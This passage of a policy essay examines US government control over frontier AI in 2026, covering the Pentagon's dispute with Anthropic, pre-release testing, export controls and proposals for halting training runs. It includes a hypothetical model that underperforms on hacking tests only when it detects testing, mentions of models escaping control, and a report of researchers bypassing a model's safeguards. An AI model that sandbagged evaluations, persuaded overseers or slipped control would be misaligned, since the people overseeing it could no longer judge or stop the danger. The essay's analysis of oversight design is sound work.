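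The majority rejected the claim of retaliation. It found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not because the company favored more regulation of AI. It also found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest its exclusion. It concluded that the president and the secretary of war must decide how to balance the competing risks.

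Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the government may not use this law to blacklist a company for "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that at the hearing in May she had called Hegseth's decision a spectacular overreach, while Rao described Claude as "a fundamental black box".

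The judges disagreed mainly about whether a supplier has to mean harm. The two courts may have differed partly because the 2010 law refers to an "adversary" and the 2018 law to "any person". But Henderson and Katsas disagreed even though they were reading the same law. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling even though Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

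The majority's strongest argument was about reliability, because a commander cannot plan an operation around a tool that may refuse an order. It is less clear that the overseas operation was evidence of that risk. By Lin's account, an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a conversation with another supplier, but the company did nothing to stop its use. Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection.

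The need for reliability is a better reason to stop buying Claude than to designate Anthropic a security risk. The government argued in California that its ordinary purchasing powers would not address Anthropic's role as a subcontractor. Lin answered that Michael's memorandum had not raised this concern and that normal procurement rules already cover subcontractors.

### The rehearing petition

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) describes its four arguments:

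- The majority's reading of the 2018 law gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive.
- Hegseth skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required, and justified this with a single sentence about urgency. The majority was wrong to call the error harmless.
- The Constitution requires notice before a national security designation unless the government shows a particular need to act at once. Under the ruling, an American company gets less protection than an alleged foreign terrorist organization.
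- Hegseth's own words about the company's rhetoric and "ideology" are evidence of retaliation, and the majority disregarded them.

The petition was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed panel rulings that had favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work on them, while Lin's ruling against the wider bans remains in effect.

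### Whether a supplier should be able to refuse

The democratic argument for the Pentagon is strong. Voters can remove a president and Congress can outlaw a surveillance program, but nobody elected Anthropic's managers. A supplier's limits could also lead to deaths if officers had to ask permission during an operation. Michael stated in a court declaration that, at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders expected the department to call them in real time for an exception to either restriction. Lin found no evidence that the company wanted any role in operations beyond its usage policy. But if Michael's account is accurate, the policy alone could have given Anthropic a say during a battle.

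Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes a moderate version of the government's case. He is a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute and filed his own brief in support of the Pentagon. He accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but he objects to a supplier that takes the contract, becomes essential to military missions and still reserves control over lawful uses.

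This is a good reason to end a contract, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. But it doesn't justify keeping the company out of business that has nothing to do with the military. Rabi had made a similar objection to the withdrawal of Oppenheimer's clearance. Like Trump's order of February 27, the withdrawal reached far beyond the agency in the dispute.

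Losing the July agreement would have cost Anthropic at most $200 million over two years. The company estimated that the full set of measures would cost it several billion dollars in 2026 alone, at least twenty times as much per year. A company with many other customers can afford to give up one contract on principle, but few could risk the larger loss. The threat of a designation therefore gives the government far more power over a supplier's terms than the contract does.

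Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment to Anthropic's. CCIA, a technology trade group, argues in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the September ruling widens the meaning of "supply chain risk" and leaves contractors uncertain. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports that lawyers have suggested contractors consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely. An engineer at another AI company who thinks a model is unfit for a military task now has to persuade managers who know what happened to Anthropic.

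Liability was of little help to Anthropic. Du Pont could demand an indemnity in 1942 because an accident at a plutonium plant might have ruined the company. Lin's ruling mentions no comparable term, and Anthropic based its refusal on reliability and principle, not on the cost of a lawsuit. The people who would suffer most from an autonomous weapon's targeting error had no part in the negotiations.

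Anthropic still had some safety authority after the designation. It kept its restrictions, and if the Pentagon does not use Claude at all, it cannot use Claude in an autonomous weapon. But the Pentagon can turn to a competitor, much as the PLA can when a Chinese company declines a job. The refusal then keeps one company out of the work and does not make the work safer.

Anthropic had more influence when it had something that competitors could not yet supply. In April 2026 it announced Mythos, a model with advanced cybersecurity skills that it withheld from the public, and briefed government officials on it. News reports said that the NSA had begun using it. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* reported that by early May the White House was drafting guidance that would let agencies get around the designation and adopt Anthropic's new models. The scientists at Los Alamos had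 similarly avoided military uniforms because the Army could not build the bomb without them. They kept that advantage for more than two years, while Anthropic's lasted only weeks before OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos, according to the same Axios article.

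## US government testing of AI models before release, 2024–2026

Unlike the Pentagon, which bargained with Anthropic as a customer, the Commerce Department tests AI models that it isn't buying, often before the public can use them. Companies volunteered for these tests and kept the right to release a model whatever the testers found. In June 2026, however, the government forced two of Anthropic's models off the market and asked OpenAI to hold back one of its models.

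### The testing agreements

In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding with the US AI Safety Institute. The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. It would get access to each company's major new models before and after release, and it planned to suggest safety improvements together with its British counterpart (NIST, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*). The memoranda were not legally binding (Jackson 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*).

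The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its two earlier agreements to reflect the commerce secretary's directives, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

The center focuses on abilities that affect national security. Developers often give it a version of the model with reduced or no safeguards, because testers learn little about whether a model can write an attack if it refuses to try. Experts from other agencies can join the testing, and some tests can take place in classified facilities. By May the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

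The companies and agencies involved see the test results, but the public has no right to them. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests. A bad result also cannot delay a release by itself. NIST describes the aim of the testing as "voluntary product improvements", so a company that disagrees with a finding can still release its model.

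This reverses the roles in Aghion and Tirole's model. The developer has the formal right to decide, and the government's testers can only make proposals. Their advice should count most when they know something the developer does not. Nuclear weapons are a likely example, since a developer's engineers usually lack security clearance and cannot tell whether an AI model's answers about bomb design are correct. On most other subjects, the developer knows its model much better than the testers do.

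### The order of June 2, 2026

By the spring of 2026, the best models could find and exploit software flaws quickly enough to worry security officials. The White House drafted an executive order on testing them, but officials argued for weeks over how strict and how mandatory the tests should be, as Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported. The draft asked companies to submit models up to 90 days before release. Industry representatives objected that this would slow their products, and the final version reduced the limit to 30 days, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026).

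Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. Its full text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), and Section 3 lays out the process:

1. Three agencies develop a "classified benchmarking process" to measure the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to find the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
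2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building meets that definition. The director of the NSA decides.
3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for "up to 30 days" before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together select those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

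Section 3(c) adds that nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

Under the order, the 30 days come before a model's release to trusted partners, although news reports often described them as a review before public release. Officials therefore see the model before the banks and utilities that it might endanger. Thirty days is the maximum, and the order sets no minimum, so a company that offered two days would still be following it.

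The threshold depends only on hacking ability. It would not cover a model that could help someone make a dangerous biological virus but had only ordinary hacking ability. The Congressional Research Service sees this as part of a shift from AI safety to AI security since President Trump rescinded President Biden's AI order in January 2025.

| | Role in designing the tests and the framework | Role in deciding which models are covered |
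|---|---|---|
| NSA | Shares responsibility | Its director decides |
| CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency | Shares responsibility | Advises |
| Treasury Department | Shares responsibility | None named |
| National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser | Advise | Advise |
| Commerce Department, through the director of NIST | Advises | None named |

The department with almost two years of experience testing models thus has no named role in deciding which ones count. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It recommends that federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the tests, and that NIST publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. Such centers take no money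 from AI developers, but the ones the paper names work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the agency whose work they checked.

The agencies may also lack the staff, and the order provided no new money. CISA has lost a third of its employees and nearly all its senior career officials under Trump, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute.

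The law firm WilmerHale concluded in *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* that developers still control when they release their models and that the government has no veto. It also warned that the order's provisions might end up in procurement standards and contracts. Developers that sell to the government would then find it hard to opt out.

### Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

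Section 3(c) limits only what Section 3 authorizes, and Section 5 preserves agencies' existing legal powers. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days after Trump signed the order.

On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It also gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. On the evening of June 12 it received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the directive gave no specific reason. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

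The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get past Fable 5's safeguards and have it identify software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that weaker models already on the market could find the same flaws and write the same code. If so, the withdrawal did little to protect anyone. But this is the company's account, and the government did not publish one.

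Anthropic trained a new filter that stops the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocks more harmless requests. Anthropic says the department's own experts at CAISI tested both the new safeguards and the old ones, whose weakness had prompted the order, and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". It is unclear whether anyone consulted these researchers before the order.

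On June 26 the government let about 100 organizations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. The order had also cut off the NSA, which had been using Mythos, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026).

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) identifies the export control law of 2018 as the order's probable legal basis. The law lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a license for a particular export. The department had often sent such letters about chips bound for China, but never one that covered every foreigner in the world. Some observers suspected that the government was singling out Anthropic over its dispute with the Pentagon.

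The government's treatment of OpenAI is some evidence against that suspicion. In late June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to partners the government had approved. Axios called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A person familiar with the talks said officials stepped in because GPT-5.6 had abilities like those of Mythos. The government still treated Anthropic differently, giving it an order three days after its launch rather than a request beforehand.

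OpenAI agreed to a staggered rollout in which the government had to clear customers before they could use the model (Roytburg and Nolan, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, 2026). Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, told employees that this was not the arrangement he wanted in the long term. CAISI did further tests while OpenAI's engineers waited in Washington to answer questions, and OpenAI released the model widely on July 9. Altman said that OpenAI had made "many changes" after talks with the administration, and he called the administration's technical abilities impressive (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026).

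A White House official denied that the government had approved the launch, telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies" (*Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026). This accurately describes the June order. But the Commerce Department had just forced a competitor's best models off the market, and any company in OpenAI's position would have found the request hard to refuse.

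The government therefore had considerable real authority over the release but no formal authority. Some of this real authority may have come from what the testers found, as in Aghion and Tirole's model, and some from the government's ability to punish a refusal by other means, which the model leaves out. Because the government claimed no authority, it did not have to publish a standard, give reasons or offer an appeal. Anthropic itself holds that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set by statute.

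### The secret framework

The order gave officials until August 1 to turn Section 3 into a working framework. On August 4 they presented it at the White House to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and others. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the companies at the meeting agreed to it. Companies had sent in changes to an earlier draft, but at the meeting nobody could scan or photograph the final document. Participants have since had to work largely from memory, according to *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (Axios, 2026).

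Most of what the public knows comes from people at these meetings, whom Axios interviewed for *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). The framework covers closed models (those users can reach only through the developer) that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks. It doesn't clearly define either condition. One person told Axios that companies are simply supposed to know when they are building a frontier model.

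Open models, which anyone can download, are exempt. This is a large gap, because they are the ones a developer cannot withdraw after release.

During the 30 days, several officials, rather than a single office, would review the model. The developer would keep it in a high-security environment, limit employees' access to it and log everyone who used it. These precautions could prevent theft. But if the access limits also applied to the company's safety researchers, they would, like the Manhattan Project's compartmentalization, keep away some of the people most likely to notice a problem.

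The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold, but not the framework. A White House official argued that the administration has no duty to "broadcast" a document merely because it is unclassified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Keeping the benchmark secret makes sense because a company that knew the questions could train its model to pass, or to fail and avoid review. That reason does not apply to rules about who reviews a model and what happens afterward.

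Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" (Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported a worry that the secrecy could also defeat the framework's purpose, because companies that officials did not brief may stay out of a program they know little about. It quoted Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, who called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Officials at the same meeting said they planned a public event to promote the framework.

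On August 7 the nonprofit Protect Democracy filed a Freedom of Information Act request for the framework's complete text, the names of the participating companies, and the legal authority for the framework. On September 1 it sued two White House offices and the Commerce and Treasury departments, as it explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). It also moved for a preliminary injunction to make them process the request faster. The two sides reached an agreement that month. The Office of the National Cyber Director still declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

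### The center in November 2026

While the White House worked on the framework, the Commerce Department's testing center was losing staff. The Associated Press reported on the center's condition on November 8 in a story that ABC News published as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). By then the center had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In April the department hired a director and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also served as acting director.

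Two former officials told the AP that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect people who still work there, so outsiders cannot check their account. The center had also stopped publishing its findings on the safety of particular AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

Critics fear that political appointees could weaken or withhold findings that embarrass the industry. Others told the AP that working closely with the White House could bring the center more attention and money. Both could happen. The Commerce Department already promotes the industry whose products it tests, as the AEC did with nuclear power. And because the reporting line is informal, staff have no written rule to cite if someone asks them to change a result.

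The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the center. It said in a statement that Trump had formally established a Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is his preferred term for AI) and had asked his council of science and technology advisers for a report on the risks. It also promised continued American leadership.

The center's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart, now called the UK AI Security Institute, receives. The two planned in 2024 to advise companies together, and the British institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release. American officials have reportedly asked companies to let US agencies test new models before the British do. They might have a good reason, since a test could reveal an ability that the United States would not want even an ally to learn about. But testing first would also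 let American officials seek changes or restrictions before hearing a second opinion from a better-funded institute that does not answer to the White House.

### Secrets that belong to companies

Companies can keep safety information from the public even if no official has classified it. The June order makes the government's access to a model subject to "confidentiality" and "nondisclosure requirements", so a government tester who found a serious danger might have to keep quiet to protect the company's secrets.

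Employees have similar obligations. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

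The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. He replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The public cannot tell which account is right, because the information the researchers allegedly mishandled is still confidential. A company needs to punish real leaks, since a stolen model could do great harm. But the remaining employees now know that contact with an outside evaluator can come up in a dismissal, and the cautious ones will probably share less. A private employer can usually act with much less formality than the government did when it revoked Oppenheimer's security clearance, which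 followed a hearing that was unfair but included written charges.

METR, an outside evaluator, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that November, using internal data that Anthropic gave it access to. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

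That safety reason is plausible, but a company that only wanted to protect a commercial lead would give the same one, and readers without the evidence cannot tell the two motives apart. In METR's favor, it disclosed the redactions and published conclusions that were awkward for Anthropic, including that the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Readers still have to trust METR's judgment of evidence they cannot see.

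Government officials are not allowed to classify a document to hide an error, and insiders can challenge classification decisions. A company can write confidentiality rules that include neither safeguard.

### Who pays and who is liable

| | Testing agreements | June order and framework | Export controls on Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Companies pay for the models and the government for the testers | Agencies use their existing budgets | Anthropic and its customers bore the cost |
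| Who may know and speak? | The company and the agencies, and the center has stopped publishing | Officials and invited companies | The government kept the order secret, but Anthropic described it |
| Who can say no? | The company | The company, on paper | The Commerce Department |
| Who is liable? | NIST has announced no terms on liability | Nobody gains a claim against the government | Neither side has announced any compensation |

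The wartime OSRD could end a line of research by not renewing a contract. The Commerce Department has no such power over frontier models because it does not pay for them, and its testers depend on the companies that make them. In June Anthropic promised government evaluators a "significant compute allocation", help from its technical staff and earlier access to its models. This support makes better tests possible, but a company could withdraw it, and the center has little money of its own.

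No one has promised the developers an indemnity like du Pont's, so they keep whatever liability they have for harm their models cause, which gives them a reason to be cautious. The government takes on very little liability, because under Section 5(c) the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the United States, its agencies or its employees. A hospital that lost its records to a model the NSA had tested could not use the order to sue the agency, and neither could a developer that lost sales because it had agreed to wait.

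## Proposals for a government role in building frontier AI

By late 2026 the US government had tested, restricted and bought frontier models, but private companies still built them. Several proposals would have the state fund or direct this work. Most cover money and computer chips in detail but include little about who could halt the work.

### A Manhattan Project or an Apollo program

The best-known proposal came from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on China. Its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), approved by all 12 commissioners, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The commissioners wanted Congress to let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies. They also wanted the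 secretary of defense to give AI supplies a "DX rating", the higher of two priority ratings for defense orders, so that suppliers would have to serve the project first.

The commissioners did not mention safety in this recommendation or name anyone who could stop the program. Multiyear contracts would also remove a regular chance to stop it. The OSRD's contracts often ran for about six months, after which the sponsor had to decide whether to continue.

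Matt Chessen, a former diplomat, and Craig Martell, the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, prefer the Apollo program to the Manhattan Project as a model in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). They estimate that each program cost about 0.4 percent of American economic output a year, or $100 billion today, but Apollo was public and led by civilians. They argue that a secret military project would concentrate power, lose the public's trust and provoke a race with China that the United States might not win, because China builds power plants and data centers so quickly.

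Chessen and Martell's program would pay for safety research, among much else, but they do not say who could halt a dangerous training run either. If the program were open, scientists could at least publish a worrying result and outsiders could check it. It is uncertain how open the program could stay, since Chessen and Martell also want to protect the most expensive models from theft as critical national assets.

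### Control without ownership

Some analysts expect the government to gain control of frontier AI gradually, without buying the companies. They call this "soft nationalization". Officials would choose from measures such as security rules, monitoring, and limits on who may work at a company, what it may release and how much computing power it may use. These analysts think a full takeover is unlikely because companies such as Google and Microsoft are worth more than a trillion dollars each and have built AI into the rest of their business. Others reply that a government that was frightened enough would find a way around the legal and financial obstacles.

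Soft nationalization is a forecast, so it does not assign anyone the power to halt a model. The events of June 2026 fit the forecast well, since the government used an export law against Anthropic and made an informal request to OpenAI without owning either company. Officials may be able to stop a model under laws that Congress wrote for other purposes, but none of them has a duty to stop an unsafe one.

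### An allied partnership

Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, proposes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) that the United States, its allies and private companies jointly carry out the largest training runs at heavily guarded sites. They would start with a pilot project, expand it if it went well and eventually absorb the remaining projects. Belfield thinks this partnership could be safer and more legitimate than a project run by one country or by large technology companies.

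He pairs the partnership with domestic regulation. Developers would submit a risk assessment before a large training run, and regulators might eventually gain the power to refuse permission. A company that did not comply could lose access to advanced chips. These rules would let outsiders stop a company's work. But regulators might be less strict with a project their own government had helped pay for, as the AEC's commissioners were with reactors.

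### A centralized project with safety features

The most detailed plan for halting the work is in Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*. Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should bring AGI development under its direct control. She asks what would make such a project less dangerous if it did:

- Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run for a short time, and the president could order a halt at once.
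- A civilian board of technical experts would decide whether the run resumed. Congress would make its decisions binding, unlike those of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board.
- The project would need the board's approval at fixed points, such as before training begins and before staff use the model for research.
- Separate teams would audit the project's safety practices and estimate the risk of a catastrophe.

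She argues that a single project could set one threshold for pausing without the risk that a less careful company would overtake it. This would remove competition between American companies but not with other countries, which could be just as strong a reason to keep going.

### The Genesis Mission

The government already has a large AI program, but it differs from those proposed. President Trump began it in November 2025 with an executive order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Trump, 2025). The order directs the Energy Department to join its supercomputers and scientific data in a single platform for AI experiments, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025). The Institute for Law & AI notes that the administration presents the mission as an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

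By November 24, 2026, the mission had 297 research projects at 369 institutions, according to the Department of Energy's *FACT SHEET* (2026). One project applies AI to the design and licensing of nuclear plants, and another simulates the electric grid. These projects use AI in science, so they do not bear on who could halt the training of a new frontier model.

The mission has brought the national laboratories and the frontier developers together. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signers of memoranda of understanding. The department says the mission's consortium also includes all 17 of its national laboratories and five nuclear weapons plants and sites. The department's *United States and Japan Announce Historic $1 Billion Partnership* names Japan as the mission's first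 international partner.

The OSRD paid its contractors, but companies provide much of the support for the Genesis Mission. According to *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026), Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others were contributing $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits in October 2026. The department put the total at $2.5 billion in November. The department also pays for research, and in March it offered $293 million. Either side could therefore hurt the program by withdrawing. Anthropic was contributing even though the Pentagon had labeled it a supply chain risk.

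The Department of Energy's *Sample OT and Project Agreements for DE FOA 0003612 REV1a* leaves operational and technical details, including who owns the inventions, to a separate agreement for each project, so the terms can differ. The *FFDG Prime Contract* for running Fermilab, a physics laboratory near Chicago, lets an outside partner release general information about its work but requires the department's approval for a press release. The department may not unreasonably withhold or delay approval, which would help a partner that wanted to announce a danger, though the two could still disagree about what is reasonable.

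### The Defense Production Act

For a larger project, the government might not need the companies' consent. The Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that Congress must renew periodically, lets a president control the distribution of scarce supplies and require companies to accept national defense contracts. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests the government could use it to take so much computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model. Private development would then stop without any company changing owners. Lawyers dispute whether this would work, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts.

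Such an order would stop every frontier project except the government's own. The act can also weaken a developer's ability to refuse the government, as Hegseth's threat to use it against Anthropic showed.

### One warning under three contracts

Suppose the Energy Department pays for a three-month training run at a national laboratory. An AI company operates the laboratory, the results are classified, and the government has promised to cover the company's losses. Halfway through, a company scientist notices that the model does badly on hacking tests only when it can tell it is being tested. She suspects the model is hiding an ability, which would mean nobody knows how dangerous it is. The contract determines what happens next.

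| | Loose research contract | Operating contract | Contract with a safety letter and a board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can pause the run | The company's managers | The managers or the department's contracting officer | Any member of the technical staff, or the president |
| Who decides whether it resumes | The company | The contracting officer, if the officer stopped it | The outside board |
| Who receives a written warning | Whoever the company chooses | The company's managers and the department | The board, the department, the president and Congress |

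Under a **loose research contract**, like those of the OSRD, the company has promised only to investigate a research problem and report what it finds. The scientist's manager can stop the run immediately without asking anyone, and the company will still be paid. But the manager can also tell her to carry on. The final report is not due until the end, so officials may first read about the problem after the model is finished, and in the company's own words. By then the company will be hoping for a new contract and will want to show them a success. The scientist cannot go to the press, because the results are secret.

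Under an operating contract, the government owns the computers and the model, and the department has approved the company's safety system. The manager has to tell the department about hazards, and the contracting officer can stop the work if danger is imminent. If a scientist finds signs that the model is hiding its abilities, the manager has reason to hesitate before reporting it, because the company gets no extra time or fee if the officer halts the work. The officer also has reason to hesitate when half the budget is already spent and only the company can explain the finding. It is also unclear whether a model that hides its abilities counts as an imminent danger under rules meant for fires and radiation. A scientist on another team may have seen the same pattern in different tests, but compartmentalization bars the two from telling each other.

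If the manager and the officer let the run continue, the scientist can report the danger to the department's inspector general. A 2013 law protects contractors' employees who disclose "a substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that such a danger is hard to prove for AI because experts disagree about how likely and how near the risks are. The scientist has only a suspicion and one set of tests. The department could also withdraw her clearance, and outsiders would have little power to review its reasons. Most likely, the run continues and her warning stays in a classified file.

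**The contract with a safety letter and a board** combines Hastings-Woodhouse's proposals with the annual letters written by the directors of the nuclear weapons laboratories. A scientist who suspects a threat calls a duty officer, who stops the run without judging whether she is right. The officer has no contact with the model, so it cannot talk the officer out of stopping. Within an hour, the scientist sends her reasons to the audit and risk teams. If they take the threat seriously, her report reaches the board and a senior official a few hours later.

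The run resumes only if the company presents a safety case, which is an evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable, and a supermajority of the board accepts it. On a five-member board with a two-thirds rule, four members would have to agree, so two could keep the run stopped. The laboratory's director also writes a letter that must reach the president and Congress unchanged.

If the audit and risk teams dismiss her concern, the scientist can take it to three experts outside her chain of command. Hastings-Woodhouse borrows this procedure from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Someone else can present the case to keep her anonymous, but in a secret project only a few people would have seen the tests, so her managers could probably guess who raised the concern.

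Letting any employee stop the run invites false alarms and sabotage, but the short time limit on each stop reduces the time lost. If each of 1,000 employees raised one false alarm every eight years and each alarm stopped the run for an hour, the project would lose 125 hours a year, or 1.4 percent of its time. Hastings-Woodhouse also considers a weaker rule, under which employees could only request a pause, but a request might take too long in an emergency.

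The board is easier to defeat. The White House took away the nuclear safety board's main power by leaving its seats empty. Leaving seats empty would not work here if the run needed a vote to resume, because the run would stay stopped. A president who wanted it to continue would have to appoint members who would vote for it or persuade Congress to change the law. But if the contract let the run resume unless the board objected, empty seats would remove the check.

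Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025. She concludes that pauses would probably be necessary, and they could be long. Officials who had set up the project to win a race would then face great pressure to relax the rule.

The government indemnifies the company under all three contracts, so the company has little financial reason to want a halt. Du Pont had the same protection in 1942 but would not have profited from hurrying. An AI company that hopes to sell later versions of the model has more to gain from finishing on time.

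### Whether the nuclear comparison misleads

All these proposals borrow from the history of nuclear technology, and many writers doubt that AI resembles it closely enough. The government could have ended the Manhattan Project by not paying for it, but it cannot end frontier AI that way because frontier AI is privately funded. In Caixin's *不，人工智能竞赛不是当代的“曼哈顿计划”* ("No, the AI race is not today's Manhattan Project", 2026), the historian Adam Tooze argues that the AI threat is new because it came from the private sector, from the commercial logic behind search engines and advertising. In his view, talk of Los Alamos makes the present danger look cleaner than it is.

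Tooze's objection is strong against comparisons with the bomb but weaker against comparisons with nuclear power. Utilities spent their own money on reactors, and the government could still refuse them a license. But Congress had given it that power by statute, whereas no federal statute requires a license to train or release an AI model.

AI companies also sell their product to the public. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, cites two experts who find nothing in the nuclear world comparable to releasing a powerful general-purpose tool to the public. The harm would come later, from some of the tool's many users, and a contract with the developer does not bind those users. Gibbons still finds it useful to compare the head of an AI company, who can decide alone to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people, to an American president, who can order a nuclear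 strike alone.

The main reply is that some of the worst dangers could come before release. A model might escape its developers' control during training, or someone might steal it while only employees were using it. A halt at that stage could prevent the harm, regardless of what the company planned to sell.

AI models are harder to control than nuclear weapons because anyone who obtains a model's files can copy them, while a country that wants a bomb needs uranium or plutonium. Chessen and Martell say that the techniques behind current AI have spread worldwide since 2017 and that attempts to keep them secret will probably fail. Halting work at one laboratory would not stop other developers or recover a stolen copy.

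Belfield answers that the hardware is easier to control than nuclear materials. Many steps in the production of AI chips depend on only one to three companies worldwide, while each of the goods that nuclear exporters jointly control has 6 to 59 manufacturers. In 2024 he thought regulators could focus on the five to ten largest companies. He admits his case would be much weaker if new methods needed far less computing power or let developers spread a training run over many sites. Chip controls also work best before a model exists, since running a finished model takes much less computing power than training it. That is a reason to decide, before a training run starts, who can halt it.

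### Mistaken beliefs about a rival

The most common argument against a halt is that a rival would carry on, but American leaders have been wrong about their rivals before. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first, but in June 1942 Germany's leaders decided against a major bomb program. In the late 1950s American intelligence warned that the Soviet Union might soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. According to a secret 1961 estimate, the Soviet Union had four, about a tenth of the American number.

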